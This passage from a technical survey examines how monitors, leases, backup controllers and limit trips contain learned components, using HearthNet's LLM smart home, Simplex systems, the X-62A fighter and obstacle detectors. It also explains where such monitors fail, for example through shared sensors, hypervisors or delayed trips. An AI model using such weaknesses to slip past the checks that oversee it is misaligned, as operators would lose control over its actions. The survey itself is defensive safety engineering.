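2. If the model service is slow or briefly down, try again or use another available model. The decision to retry depends on the transaction, the chance of a second failure and the time left.
3. If every model service is down, use a small model built into the main application, which needs fewer inputs.

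Retries can leave no time for a fallback. If the customer's system waits 300 milliseconds and each attempt may take 100, three failed attempts use all of it, while stopping after two leaves 100 milliseconds for the fallback. The fallback models can also run alongside the main one, so that their scores are ready if it fails. This multiplies the computing required, so the paper suggests reserving it for large payments.

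Trustly measured accuracy by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is higher when a model catches more fraud and flags fewer honest payments. The worst of the ordinary fallback models scored about 9 per cent below the main model. The built-in model scored 58 per cent below it, but handled fewer than one in ten million payments. The paper doesn't report how much traffic the other fallbacks carried, or how much fraud got through during outages.

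Corrupted data remain the design's main weakness. Sending requests to the right fallback is easy once somebody has flagged a source as unhealthy, but the design has no way to detect when a bank is sending data that look plausible but are wrong. The main application is also a shared element, so if it goes down, the last fallback fails too.

### Permission that runs out

A permission to act can also expire at a stated time. Such a permission is called a lease. In many computer systems the holder must keep renewing a lease to retain it, so if the holder or the issuer stops communicating, the permission ends without anyone revoking it.

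*HearthNet* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter version in a smart home run by large language models. A root agent interprets the resident's request and passes tasks to manager agents, which control lights, speakers and a television. To change a device, a manager must propose each action to the root agent, which checks the proposal and issues a short-lived lease for that action alone. HearthNet does not renew leases, so if the root agent stops responding, the managers soon become unable to change any device.

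Each lease specifies the manager, the device, the permitted operation and its range of values, an expiry time and a reason. It also lists which version of the policy and of the household's shared records the root agent relied on. Adapters, which are simple conventional programs in front of the devices, reject any command whose lease is missing, expired, out of scope or tied to an old version of the records. The version check is useful because even a two-second-old command can rely on outdated information about the house.

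With a heartbeat, by contrast, the receiver has to act when the signal stops. HearthNet's managers also send heartbeats to the root agent, which marks a manager as unresponsive after two missed intervals. But if the link to that manager is broken, an order withdrawing its permission may never arrive. A lease needs no such order because the permission already includes a deadline. The watchdog in a plant has a similar effect, since it sits at the receiving end and each heartbeat in effect renews the host's authority over the whole plant. A lease can cover just one operation on one lamp.

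Leases have two drawbacks that heartbeats mostly avoid. First, the issuer and the receiver need clocks that agree. If a lease lasts 10 seconds and the adapter's clock is 15 seconds slow, the adapter will accept the lease for 25 seconds. Second, and more serious for machinery, an expired lease blocks the next command but doesn't undo the last one. Zhan and colleagues don't describe a step that returns a device to a default when its lease ends, so a heater that a manager had switched on would stay on. SOL's Actuator does take that step.

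In live tests the system rejected all five stale commands and all five expired or invalid leases, with no false rejections. With only five trials of each kind, the failure rate could still be as high as 45 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence, if the trials were independent. However, the checks only compare recorded values, so they should behave the same way every time. Zhan and colleagues tested four agents and about ten devices, and assumed that agents may crash but never cheat. The root agent and the message broker that connects all the agents run on one small computer. If it failed, the residents could not change anything through HearthNet.

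### Fresh and wrong

HearthNet completed four of five runs of its main coordination task. In the fifth, the agent that operates a phone misidentified an app's icon. No lease could have prevented this, because the lease covers the operation that the root agent approved, and the phone agent made its mistake while carrying that operation out.

SOL's largest figure, a 268 per cent rise in power use, has the same explanation. The broken overclocking model delivered a new prediction every second, always the top frequency. None of these predictions had expired, so the timer did not reject them, and the increase lasted until the researchers switched on the model check. The same broken model performed well on a database-like program that always benefits from faster cores, so the fault would have stayed hidden there until the program's requirements changed.

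Catching such errors means looking at results. *How I learned to stop worrying and love learned OS policies* (Saxena, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from LinnOS, a system that predicts whether a read from a solid-state disk will be fast or slow. If LinnOS predicts a slow read, it sends the request to another disk that holds a copy. If it wrongly predicts a fast one, the request waits at a slow disk. The researchers added a rule that calculates the rate of these mistakes every second and switches the model off if the rate exceeds 5 per cent. In the run they present, average waiting times fell after the rule took effect.

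They also criticise SOL for tying each check to a single agent, because two agents may each pass their own checks and together starve a third program of processor time. They propose stating the desired result for the whole system, such as "no ready task waits more than 100 milliseconds", and enforcing it in the operating system's core. They concede that several such rules could conflict, with the fix for one violation causing another.

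Any check on results is delayed, because it can't detect a problem until something has gone wrong. That delay is acceptable in LinnOS, where a wrong prediction causes a slow read, and in SmartOverclock, where it wastes ten seconds of electricity. But a machine that falls over within a second of a bad command needs a check that works before the command takes effect.

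## A pendulum and a rover: a learned controller and its backup on one chip

When the controller balancing a pole makes a mistake, the pole immediately starts to fall, and soon no motor can bring it back upright. The monitor has to switch to the backup controller while it can still keep the pole from falling over. The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and others developed at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s, arranges software so that this switch happens in time.

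### A controller nobody has to trust

Simplex began as a way to upgrade factories and military equipment while they were running. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a plant whose researchers had found a way to raise yield and quality. The line manager rejected the improvement because it meant editing several hundred lines of control code whose author had left, and the last attempt to edit that code had stopped the process completely.

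Redundant computers don't remove this risk. If three computers vote and engineers upgrade one, the other two outvote it and the upgrade has no effect. If they upgrade two and the new software has a bug, the two faulty computers outvote the correct one. Sha and colleagues call this the upgrade paradox. Their answer is analytic redundancy, in which two controllers may give different commands as long as both meet the same requirements. For example, an airliner's oxygen masks are a poor substitute for its pressurised cabin, but they keep the passengers alive if the cabin loses pressure.

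In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha explains the principle with two programs that sort a list. One is slow but proved correct, and the other is fast but too complex to verify. A small verified routine lets the fast program rearrange the items but not add, delete or alter any, then checks in a single pass that the result is in order. If the fast program gives a wrong answer or misses its deadline, the slow one takes over, so the final list is correct whatever the fast program does.

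Controlling a machine is harder, because there may be no way to tell whether a steering command is correct. But a monitor can often predict where the command would take the machine. Sha's rule is to reject any command that might lead to instability and accept all others.

A Simplex system has a high-performance but untrusted controller, a simple verified backup, and a monitor that switches between them. In 1995 the untrusted controller was ordinary new software. Sha and colleagues demonstrated the idea with a personal computer balancing a pendulum, and invited the audience to edit the controller while it ran and insert any bugs they liked. They report that these changes could improve the control but never degrade it. The argument makes no assumptions about how the untrusted controller works, so it applies equally well to a neural network.

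Sha lists three conditions for the guarantee. Faults in the complex software must not be able to corrupt the simple part (protection). The simple part must run on time (timeliness) and work correctly despite every fault the designers assume can occur (fault tolerance).

Simplex is a form of run-time assurance, in which a monitor checks a controller while it operates, so that safety doesn't depend entirely on tests done beforehand. Engineers have used the same arrangement in obstacle detection and in flight tests of machine-learning pilots. According to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), engineers disagree about how much to demand of the backup. Some require extensive verification of the backup, the monitor and the switch, so that regulators can accept an advanced controller that nobody can verify, while others don't assume that the backup has been verified.

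### The recoverable region

*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines when the backup must take over. A state of the machine is admissible if it satisfies every safety constraint. It is recoverable if the backup can start from it and keep the machine in recoverable states from then on. Every recoverable state is admissible, but some admissible states are not recoverable. For example, a rover speeding towards a wall one metre away has not hit it yet, but may be unable to avoid it.

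Take a hypothetical rover travelling at 2 m/s. Its backup can brake at 1 m/s², and 0.2 seconds pass between the decision to switch and the start of braking. The distance it needs is

speed × delay + speed² ÷ (2 × braking) = 2 × 0.2 + 2² ÷ (2 × 1) = 0.4 + 2.0 = 2.4 m.

If the monitor switches to the backup when the rover is 2 m from the wall, the rover crashes even though the backup works perfectly. The rover covers 0.4 m before the brakes act, has 1.6 m left to slow down in, and hits the wall at about 0.9 m/s.

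The recoverable region depends on speed as well as distance. By the same formula, the rover needs 0.7 m at 1 m/s and 5.1 m at 3 m/s. A monitor with one fixed distance would interfere needlessly at low speed or act too late at high speed.

Even 2.4 m is not quite enough if the monitor checks only ten times a second. A rover 2.45 m from the wall can still stop in time, but it may not be able to by the next check. Suppose the learned controller can accelerate the rover at 1 m/s². In the next 0.1 seconds the rover travels 0.205 m and reaches 2.1 m/s, and it then needs 2.625 m to stop. So the monitor has to switch to the backup when the rover is about 2.83 m from the wall.

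Designers commonly build in this margin in one of two ways. The monitor can predict the state one step ahead and switch to the backup if the prediction falls outside the recoverable region, as *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) proposes. Or designers can shrink the region beforehand by the largest change possible in one step, so that the monitor only has to check the current state. The second method takes less computing but intervenes earlier, because its margin always allows for the worst command.

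Switching back to the learned controller also needs a rule. If it took over as soon as the rover re-entered the region, it might drive the rover straight out again, and repeated switching can destabilise a machine even when each controller is stable by itself. In the path-tracking paper, the backup therefore stays in control for a minimum period, called a dwell time.

A better backup gives the learned controller more freedom. If the hypothetical rover could brake at 2 m/s², it would need only 1.4 m to stop from 2 m/s, and the network could drive a metre closer to the wall. Sha makes a similar point about the Boeing 777, whose secondary flight-control software derives from the older 747 and is less sophisticated than the normal software. The aircraft should stay within the limits that the secondary software can handle, even when the normal software is flying it.

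For most machines, nobody can calculate the recoverable region exactly. Engineers instead use a smaller region that they can prove safe, for example with barrier certificates, the mathematical proofs that Yang, Islam and colleagues use to design Simplex systems. If the proven region is much smaller than the real one, the backup takes over when it doesn't need to. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) concludes that the way designers describe the backup's recoverable region limits how well the switching logic can work. One remedy it mentions is to combine several backups.

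### One chip, two operating systems

Protection and timeliness are hard to achieve with a neural network. Networks usually run on Linux with large software libraries, which offer many openings to an attacker and take unpredictable amounts of time to run. Putting the backup on a separate computer would solve this, but a small robot can carry little extra weight and has little power or space to spare.

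*The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2026; preprint September 2025) describes a design that puts a learned controller and its backup on one chip, an AMD Zynq UltraScale+. The chip combines several processor cores with an FPGA, a block of circuitry that engineers can reconfigure for a particular task. A hypervisor, a thin software layer directly above the hardware, divides the chip into two virtual machines. The "rich" domain runs the neural network under Linux, while the "safe" domain runs the monitor and the backup.

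Each domain has its own processor cores and its own area of memory. The hypervisor can also reserve memory bandwidth and parts of the cache so that a busy network doesn't slow the backup. The rover's domains exchange data through two one-way buffers, and the rich domain can write to only one of them. On both machines, every motor command passes through the safe domain, as commands pass through the proxy in a cooling plant. If Linux crashes or an intruder takes it over, it can send bad numbers or none at all, but it cannot reach the motors directly.

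### The pendulum

The first machine is a Furuta pendulum, in which a motor turns a horizontal arm and a pole swings freely from the arm's end. The learned controller, which moves the arm to keep the pole upright, is a tiny neural network with one hidden layer of 128 neurons and 769 adjustable numbers. It was trained in simulation by an evolutionary method over 250 generations of 50 candidate networks each. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that balancing a pendulum doesn't require a neural network, but they chose the pendulum because it is fast.

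The backup is a conventional linear controller, which multiplies the error in each angle and each speed by a fixed number. To decide when it should take over, the monitor computes an instability index,

xᵀPx,

where x lists the two angles and the two speeds, and P is a table of weights that the researchers calculated in advance. The states with an index below 1 form an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere in four dimensions, inside the region from which the backup can recover.

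A simplified index with invented numbers shows why the speeds matter: (tilt ÷ 10°)² + (speed ÷ 50° per second)². The backup takes over when the index reaches 1. A pole tilted by 6° and moving at 40° per second scores 0.36 + 0.64 = 1.0, so the backup takes over even though neither the tilt nor the speed has reached its own limit. The real index can also include products of angle and speed, so that a pole falling away from the vertical scores higher than one swinging back.

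When the index reaches 1, the monitor switches to the backup. It returns control to the network only when the index drops below 0.1. Because the index grows with the square of the deviation, 0.1 corresponds to about a third of the way from perfect balance to the boundary. The gap between the two thresholds prevents rapid switching. The monitor also checks the age of the network's latest command and switches to the backup if commands arrive late or stop.

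In the main test, somebody gave the pendulum a strong push. The network had trained with small random pushes, but after this one its commands drove the pole towards instability. The monitor switched to the backup, which brought the pole back towards the vertical, and the network then resumed control. Nesti and colleagues show one such recording and a video. They don't say how many pushes they tried or how many the system recovered from, so the test shows that the mechanism can work but not how often it does.

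Over 10,000 samples, the round trip from the safe domain to the network and back took between 0.29 and 3.98 milliseconds. The control cycle lasts 4 milliseconds, so the slowest round trip left a margin of only 0.02 milliseconds. Such a small network needs little computing, so most of the variation probably comes from Linux and the neural-network software. A reply that misses the deadline should do no harm, because the backup is ready in the safe domain. Calculating the index took less than half a microsecond.

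The monitor checks the current state instead of predicting the next one, so a bad command could in principle carry the pole out of the recoverable region between two checks. Nesti and colleagues explain that processor time was short, that the ellipsoid is much smaller than the true region, and that the problem never arose in their experiments. Leaving out the prediction is reasonable for this machine, since a pole falling at 100° per second moves only 0.4° in one control cycle. The researchers also tested points on the ellipsoid's boundary in simulation, varying the physical parameters by 5 per cent, and found none from which the backup failed, though they acknowledge that this sampling is not an absolute guarantee.

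### The rover

The second machine is a small four-wheeled rover, the AgileX Scout Mini, which drove along a corridor about 20 metres long and two metres wide, with one left turn and one right turn. It carries a camera and a LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser beams. Software in the safe domain reduces the LiDAR's measurements to three distances, one ahead and one at 45° to each side. The network computes a speed and a rate of turn from these distances. The camera is used only to detect a QR code that marks the end of the course.

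The rover's wheels slip on the corridor floor, so the researchers set three safety zones by experiment instead of calculating a recoverable region. The backup limits the rover's speed to 1.5 m/s in the outermost zone and 1 m/s in the next. In the innermost zone it stops the rover, and a person has to acknowledge the stop before the network can drive again.

To check the zones ahead of the rover, the researchers commanded a constant speed close to its maximum of about 3 m/s and pointed it at a wall. The zones slowed it and it stopped before the wall. They then tried two dangerous situations:

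| Test | What the researchers did | What the monitor did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden obstacle | Threw a cardboard box in front of the moving rover | Triggered a stop within one 100-millisecond LiDAR cycle | The rover stopped |
| Simulated attack | Doubled the network's output, to a maximum of 2 m/s | Limited the speed near walls, with no full stop | The rover reached the QR code |

In the second test the rover weaved from side to side, probably because the network had never driven so fast in training. The speed limits kept it off the walls. But the researchers had made the side zones small to avoid too many needless stops in a narrow corridor. They justified this by the network's normal limit of 1 m/s, which the simulated attack removes. The rover got through the reported run, but they checked only the frontal zones at full speed.

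The normal speed limit also means that the emergency stop is the only part of the backup that can have any effect in ordinary driving. The limits of 1.5 and 1 m/s don't affect a network that never outputs a speed above 1 m/s.

In both tests, the network kept running and replying. None of the reported experiments crashed Linux, froze the network or tried to break out of the rich domain. The "attacker" published a number on a channel that the researchers had provided for this purpose, and they concede that this may not count as a proper cyber-attack. The tests are therefore stronger evidence for the switching logic than for the isolation. Three of the seven researchers also have financial ties to Accelerat, which makes the hypervisor. That is no reason to reject the results, but an independent attempt to break the isolation would be valuable.

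### What the two domains still share

With isolation, a fault in Linux or in the network no longer brings down the backup. The hypervisor becomes the part on which everything depends. This is a good exchange, because a hypervisor has far less code than Linux and engineers can examine it more thoroughly. The chip and everything that feeds it remain shared:

| Shared part | If it fails | What would help |
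|---|---|---|
| Power supply | Both controllers stop | A second supply, or brakes that engage without power |
| Processor chip | Both may stop or miscalculate | A second computer |
| Hypervisor | The domains may interfere with each other, or both may stop | A monitor in separate circuitry |
| LiDAR or angle sensors | Monitor and backup act on the same false reading | An independent sensor |

If the chip stops, the pendulum falls, because it has no safe state while upright. The rover is safe when stationary, but its motors must stop when commands cease. If they held their last speed, they would drive it into a wall.

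The safe domain is itself a single point of failure. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that Simplex keeps a machine safe only if the monitor and the backup run correctly in every control cycle, so an operating-system fault that crashes either one ends the protection. The pendulum's safe domain runs a small real-time operating system. The rover's trusted part is much larger than the word "simple" suggests. It runs a stripped-down Ubuntu Linux because the LiDAR and motor software needed it. The rich domain runs the same Ubuntu version, so a bug in that version could affect both domains. The rover's safe domain also uses ROS 2, a popular set of robotics software, which the researchers say sometimes behaved unexpectedly.

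This weakness was known long before anyone put neural networks into such systems. Bak, Chivukula and colleagues warned in *The system-level simplex architecture for improved real-time embedded system safety* (2009) that protection in application software leaves a machine exposed to errors in the operating system and the microprocessor, even if the application has been proved correct. They designed hardware and software together to survive such errors, and tested the design on a pendulum by injecting faults into the controller and the operating system. Sha likewise suggests building the backup in an FPGA, where operating-system faults cannot reach it.

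The Zynq chip already contains an FPGA, which the pendulum uses only to read the angle sensors and the rover doesn't use at all. If the monitor and the backup were moved to the FPGA, neither operating system could defeat them, although they would still share the power supply and the chip with the learned controller. Sha and colleagues addressed those shared parts in 1995 with a version that used three computers. One controlled the machine while the other two watched, and a majority could remove it from control. They report that no error or malicious act on one computer could degrade the control, even if someone had full administrator rights on that computer.

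None of this helps with a false reading from a shared sensor, a weakness that the cooling plants have too. The rover's network, monitor and backup all use the same LiDAR, so if the LiDAR reports a wall as farther away than it is, nothing stops the rover in time. The camera cannot correct the error, because no software uses it to look for obstacles. If the LiDAR reports a wall as too close, the rover only stops needlessly. Nesti and colleagues recorded neither kind of error in their experiments, and recommend adding a separate check for sensor faults.

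### SAFEXPLAIN: running a model more than once

SAFEXPLAIN, a European Union research project that began in 2022 under the Barcelona Supercomputing Center, dealt with similar problems in cars, trains and spacecraft. It planned to develop a range of safety patterns for deep learning. A function whose failure matters little could use a simple pattern, while one that must keep working after a fault would need more redundancy.

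One technique, redundant and diverse execution, runs a model several times on a single platform with a deliberate difference between the runs, then compares the answers. The difference determines which faults the comparison can reveal. Running the same network on the same image at two different times can expose a brief hardware error, since a disturbance that corrupts one run may be over before the next. It cannot expose errors the network has learned, because they recur on every run.

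Shifting the image by a few pixels before the second run goes further, because if the answer changes when the scene hasn't, at least one answer is wrong. The comparison has to allow small differences, since two good estimates of a position will rarely match exactly. But both runs use the same trained weights, so the comparison will miss any mistake that the shift doesn't change. A platform failure will also stop both runs.

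In the project's space case, a spacecraft approaches another object and uses deep learning to estimate the object's position and orientation. When two runs disagree during the approach, the spacecraft has to brake or steer away, because it would keep drifting towards the target if it only switched off its engines. It needs a usable estimate of the target's position to do this, so the comparison must raise the alarm while the last trustworthy estimate is still recent enough to guide the manoeuvre.

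## The X-62A fighter: learned agents behind a limit monitor

A fighter aircraft needs an early alarm too, because it can't stop in mid-air while somebody works out what went wrong. The X-62A is a heavily modified two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School flies from Edwards Air Force Base in California. Unlike most spacecraft, it carries a person who can take the controls. In December 2022 the school and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began letting machine-learning agents fly it. These agents are learned components that choose the aircraft's manoeuvres.

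### A second flight control system

The X-62A first flew in 1992 (Casem, 2021, *NF-16D VISTA becomes X-62A, paves way for Skyborg autonomous flight tests*). Originally named VISTA, it was used to imitate other aircraft so that test pilots could try out a design before anyone built it. *VISTA NF-16D Programmable Display System Development* (Bailey and Landers, 1998) describes a second flight control system that runs in parallel with the normal F-16 one. Once engaged in the air, the second system moves the tail surfaces, ailerons, rudder and flaps and sets the thrust. The pilot in the front seat flies through this system, while a safety pilot in the back seat can take over at any time.

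This is close to the Simplex arrangement, with a person as part of the backup. It let engineers fly unproven control software long before anyone put a neural network on board. According to *VISTA In-Flight Simulator* (2005), a brochure from Calspan, which helps run the aircraft, engineers can change the simulation system without extensive verification because it is not critical to flight safety.

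For the learned agents, the aircraft received a module called the System for Autonomous Control of the Simulation, or SACS. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe how commands from their own software travel through it:

1. SACS sends the software the state of the aircraft.
2. The software returns a roll rate and a load factor, which is the force on the aircraft in multiples of its weight (a load factor of 4 is "4 g").
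3. SACS converts the load factor into a pitch rate, the speed at which the nose should rise or fall.
4. Lower layers work out how far to move the elevator, ailerons and rudder.

### Safety trips

The experimental controller stays engaged only while the aircraft is within set limits. The Air Current, an aviation news outlet, reports that an automatic system monitors more than 200 of these limits and that the 2022 upgrade left this system unchanged. When the aircraft approaches a limit, a "safety trip" disengages the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and transfers control to the safety pilot.

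In *A Limited Evaluation of Predicting Pilot Opinion of Aircraft Handling Qualities*, Kivioja, Larson and colleagues (1996) write that the trips in the aircraft's early years covered excessive loads, sensor or computer failures, and structural excitation (vibration that could damage the airframe). There were over 100 trips at that time. Kivioja and colleagues were flying with the system by September 1995, although The Air Current dates its proof to the late 1990s. A member of the school's staff told Edwards Air Force Base's news service that the system also trips if the aircraft reaches an attitude the engineers are uncomfortable with. These trips mostly check the aircraft and its equipment, whereas the proxy in a cooling plant mostly checks commands.

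After the limit monitor trips, the safety pilot is flying an ordinary F-16 again, with its original control laws. Either pilot can also disengage the experimental system by hand.

None of these sources gives a reaction time, but Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, told The Air Current that after a trip "things still look like they're going bad initially" and then slowly improve. He advised taking a breath for a second. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports that the X-62A and its opponent came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they would have covered the remaining distance in 1.1 seconds. A safety pilot given control at that moment could do very little, so the crews had to make sure each pass was safe before it began.

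### Why stall margin is a good thing to measure

A University of York white paper on AI guardrails uses stall margin as an example of a limit on physical state. A wing produces more lift as its angle to the oncoming air increases, but only up to a critical angle. Beyond that, the air separates from the upper surface, lift drops, and the wing stalls. The stall margin is how far the wing's current angle is below the critical angle.

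Suppose the wing stalls at an angle of attack of 15° and is now at 11°, which leaves a margin of 4°. A monitor that trips when the margin falls to 2° needs a sensor, a subtraction and a comparison. It works the same way whatever the agent's reason for pulling the nose up, and whether the agent is a neural network, a person or a faulty program. The critical angle is an aerodynamic property that engineers can measure in a wind tunnel and in flight. It varies with flap setting and speed, so a real monitor may need a table of angles, but the table doesn't depend on the agent.

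This largely avoids the problem that nobody can establish a failure rate for a learned component. It also lets developers retrain or replace the agent without changing the monitor. According to Kohler, the team changed over 100,000 lines of flight-critical software across 21 test flights. A monitor that depended on the agent's internal workings might have needed to be verified again after every change.

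However, such a limit catches only errors that affect the quantity it measures. A limit on stall margin, for example, would not catch an agent that flies smoothly towards the wrong aircraft, because its stall margin stays large.

### What the flights showed

The Air Force Research Laboratory counted 12 flights with AI agents between 1 and 16 December 2022. DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) records that four developers supplied agents. The opponents were simulated. DARPA's programme manager reported no major issues, though the agents' results differed somewhat from those in simulation.

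In 2023 the agents flew against a human pilot in a real F-16. The teams started with defensive manoeuvres and worked up to nose-to-nose engagements. The safety pilots could disengage the agent with an independent switch, but Kohler reports that they never had to during the dogfights. Gray rated every flight test "low risk", meaning no riskier than flying an F-16 normally.

The flights show that a learned agent can fly a fighter through violent manoeuvres without a pilot having to step in, but the unused switch is weak evidence about rare failures. Even if all 21 flights had included dogfights and been independent trials of the same agent, the lack of interventions would be compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a true intervention rate of up to 13 per cent of flights. Ruling out a rate above one in a thousand would take about 3,000 flights without an intervention. The flights did not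 all test the same agent, because the software kept changing.

The statement also covers only the switch that pilots operate. Kohler doesn't report how often the automatic trips disengaged an agent. That number would be much more useful, because it would show whether the agents stayed within the limits unaided or the monitor repeatedly disengaged them before the pilots needed to use the switch.

### Where to set a limit

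The 1995 flights give some idea of how tight limits can hinder testing. Kivioja and colleagues wanted to test 18 sets of handling characteristics but dropped six because the system tripped off in flight or the aircraft imitated the requested characteristics poorly. They don't say how many of the six were dropped because of trips, or whether those trips were necessary, but a disengagement evidently could end a test.

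A hypothetical example shows why the designer can't just loosen the limits. Suppose an airframe can stand 9 g. The agent pulls 7.5 g in its hardest normal turns, and a gust may add another 0.5 g, bringing the load to 8 g. In a runaway pull-up, the load rises by 6 g per second and a trip takes 0.2 seconds to take effect, so the load climbs 1.2 g past the setting. The limit therefore can't be set above 7.8 g without risking the airframe, but at 7.8 g the monitor would trip when a gust hits during one of the hardest normal turns.

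| Trip setting | Hard turn with a gust (8 g) | Runaway pull-up |
|---|---|---|
| 7.5 g | Needless trip | Peaks at 8.7 g |
| 7.8 g | Needless trip | Peaks at 9.0 g |
| 8.5 g | No trip | Peaks at 9.7 g and overstresses the airframe |

No setting works here, because tolerating the gust requires one above 8 g and stopping the pull-up in time requires one no higher than 7.8 g. Waiting to see whether the load persists would prevent trips on brief gusts, but the added delay would let the load climb further in a runaway pull-up. If the trip took effect in 0.1 seconds, the load would climb only 0.6 g, and a setting of 8.2 g would meet both requirements. Restricting the agent to gentler turns would also work, but it would make the aircraft a less capable fighter.

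A needless trip of the limit monitor in a dogfight is more dangerous than a needless handover in the cooling plant, which only wasted some energy. The pilot has to take over an aircraft in a steep bank with another one close by.

### Blending instead of switching

Singletary and colleagues tried a gentler method on the X-62A in September 2024. Their software, Guardrails, doesn't wait for a limit and then disengage the pilot. It continuously mixes the pilot's command with that of an automatic backup manoeuvre, a level turn through 180 degrees:

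command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup's command.

To find λ, the software predicts the path the aircraft would follow if the backup took over now, and takes the smallest safety margin h along that path. Then λ = e^(−βh), where β is a constant the designers choose. The backup has 5 per cent of the control when βh is 3, 37 per cent when βh is 1, and all of it when the margin is zero. If the pilot commands a roll of 40 degrees per second to the right while the backup commands 20 to the left, a λ of 0.37 gives a roll of about 18 degrees per second to the right.

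The researchers flew 14 test points in five flights. They told the pilot to try to exceed a minimum and a maximum altitude, a boundary on the map and a load limit of 4 g. In the tests they present, the aircraft stayed within the altitude limits and the boundary, but the load exceeded its limit by fractions of a g because the real actuators behave in a more complex way than the software's model of them.

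The trade-off remained but was milder. Guardrails began to act relatively far from the altitude floor, and when the pilot kept pushing towards a limit, the aircraft bobbed up and down. A stronger backup would have damped this motion, but the researchers wanted the pilot to keep some control. In some tests, the aircraft also lost speed rapidly. The model leaves out changes in airspeed and assumes that the angle between the wing and the oncoming air is zero, so Guardrails did not enforce a stall margin. The researchers suggest adding limits on that angle.

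A human pilot flew all of these tests. Deliberate attempts to exceed the limits are a demanding test, but a learned agent may make mistakes that wouldn't occur to a test pilot.

### Results and upgrades in 2025 and 2026

*Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), by an Air Force test pilot, criticised the aircraft's tests for lacking real sensors, contested environments and uncooperative adversaries. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports that an agent has since used live data from an infrared sensor to intercept a T-38 jet. The agent made 27 intercepts in eight flights, and the Test Pilot School dates the flights to April 2026. Lockheed Martin doesn't give the number of failed attempts or safety trips.

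With real sensors, an agent can also pursue a false target, and limits on load or attitude wouldn't detect the mistake. Rules about where the aircraft may fly could at least limit the consequences. EIN Presswire's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* reports that in the same month the school tested "enhanced safety rules" that keep autonomous aircraft within limits set by the user. The announcement doesn't describe how the rules work or how they performed. The next upgrade will add a radar and more computing power.

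### What the agent and the safety pilot share

The safety pilot observes and judges separately from the agent, and can notice things that no engineer wrote a limit for. But the pilot and the agent share one engine and one set of control surfaces, and both depend on the flight-control computers, because an F-16 is too unstable to fly without them.

Singletary and colleagues note that high g-forces can make a pilot lose consciousness, so an agent that maneuvers too hard might leave the safety pilot unable to take over. The load trips therefore protect the safety pilot as well as the airframe.

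According to Calspan, the monitor had four redundant channels in 2005, but if all four use the same table of limits, a wrong number in that table will make them all fail together.

### Without a pilot on board

If nobody is on board, a trip can still disengage the agent and level the wings, but there is no one to hand the aircraft to. Level flight is not a safe state, because at 400 knots the aircraft covers nearly seven nautical miles a minute, and it eventually runs out of fuel. The fallback must be able to fly the aircraft home and land it, or at least take it somewhere a crash would harm nobody. A remote pilot could help, but only while the radio link works.

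The automatic manoeuvres already in use cover a much shorter period. The F-16's ground-collision system rolls the wings level and pulls up, and the pilot then takes over. Somebody likewise still has to fly the aircraft after the turn in Guardrails.

*Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) describes an automatic filter that corrects a neural network's commands while leaving the network in control. In a simulation of the X-62A, the filter prevented violations after the researchers tuned it. The filter can correct bad commands, but it can't help if the network's software fails and stops producing commands, so the aircraft would still need a complete conventional controller.

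Needless trips would also be more disruptive without a pilot aboard. On the X-62A, the safety pilot can look around, decide that nothing is wrong and set up the test again, but an uncrewed aircraft would have to abandon its task or follow a rule for re-engaging the agent. Its load limits could be looser, though, because they would have to protect only the airframe.

The X-62A is unlikely to test such a fallback without a human backup any time soon. InternetUA's *Американський винищувач із ШІ готують до нових випробувань* (2026) reports that the aircraft still flies with pilots on board for safety, and that the Air Force has received more than 30 proposals for flights in fiscal years 2027 and 2028.

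## Obstacle detection: a learned detector beside a simple one

The X-62A's limit monitor works with quantities such as load and attitude, which the aircraft's instruments measure directly, but no instrument on a self-driving car directly measures the distance to the nearest pedestrian. The car relies on a neural network to turn raw camera and lidar data into a list of objects on the road. The planning software uses that list, and so does a monitor that checks the planned path. If the network misses a parked lorry, the monitor can approve a path that runs into it.

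One solution is functional redundancy, another name for the analytic redundancy behind Simplex. The second channel uses a different method from the first, as inertial navigation does alongside satellite navigation, and it need not do the whole job. To prevent a collision, it only has to detect that something solid is ahead, not tell whether it is a lorry or a cyclist.

Bansal, Yu and colleagues (2022) argue in *Synergistic Redundancy* that learned detectors create a hazard by deciding whether an object is present and what it is in a single step, because confusion about what the object is can make the detector miss it altogether. They cite the March 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which a self-driving car under development hit a pedestrian. In an earlier survey of fatal crashes involving automated driving, the group found an established or suspected failure to detect an obstacle in every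 crash.

The group, which includes Lui Sha, known for the Simplex architecture, has since developed Synergistic Redundancy (2022), Perception Simplex (2024) and Synergistic Simplex (2026). All three designs put the same simple detector beside the learned one.

### What the simple detector guarantees

The simple detector is Depth Clustering, a geometric algorithm by Bogoslavskyi and Stachniss. Each lidar beam yields one point on whatever reflects it. Neighbouring points on a flat road are almost level with each other, while points on the back of a car form a steep line. The algorithm uses the angles of the lines between neighbouring points to discard the road and group the remaining points into obstacles. It isn't trained, so engineers can calculate when it will work.

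*Verifiable Obstacle Detection* (2022), by the same group, makes that calculation. The beams spread apart with distance, so a distant obstacle has to be taller to reflect enough of them. The required height rises in steps, because a lidar has a limited number of beams, and the researchers fitted a straight line that never falls below the steps. For the simulated lidar in the 2022 tests, detection is certain, under stated conditions, if

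height ≥ 0.037 × distance − 0.034,

with both in metres. An obstacle 0.75 m high, the figure the researchers use for the back of a saloon car, meets this requirement up to 21.2 m away. A box 0.3 m high meets it only up to 9 m. The detector may find either one sooner, but nobody can count on it.

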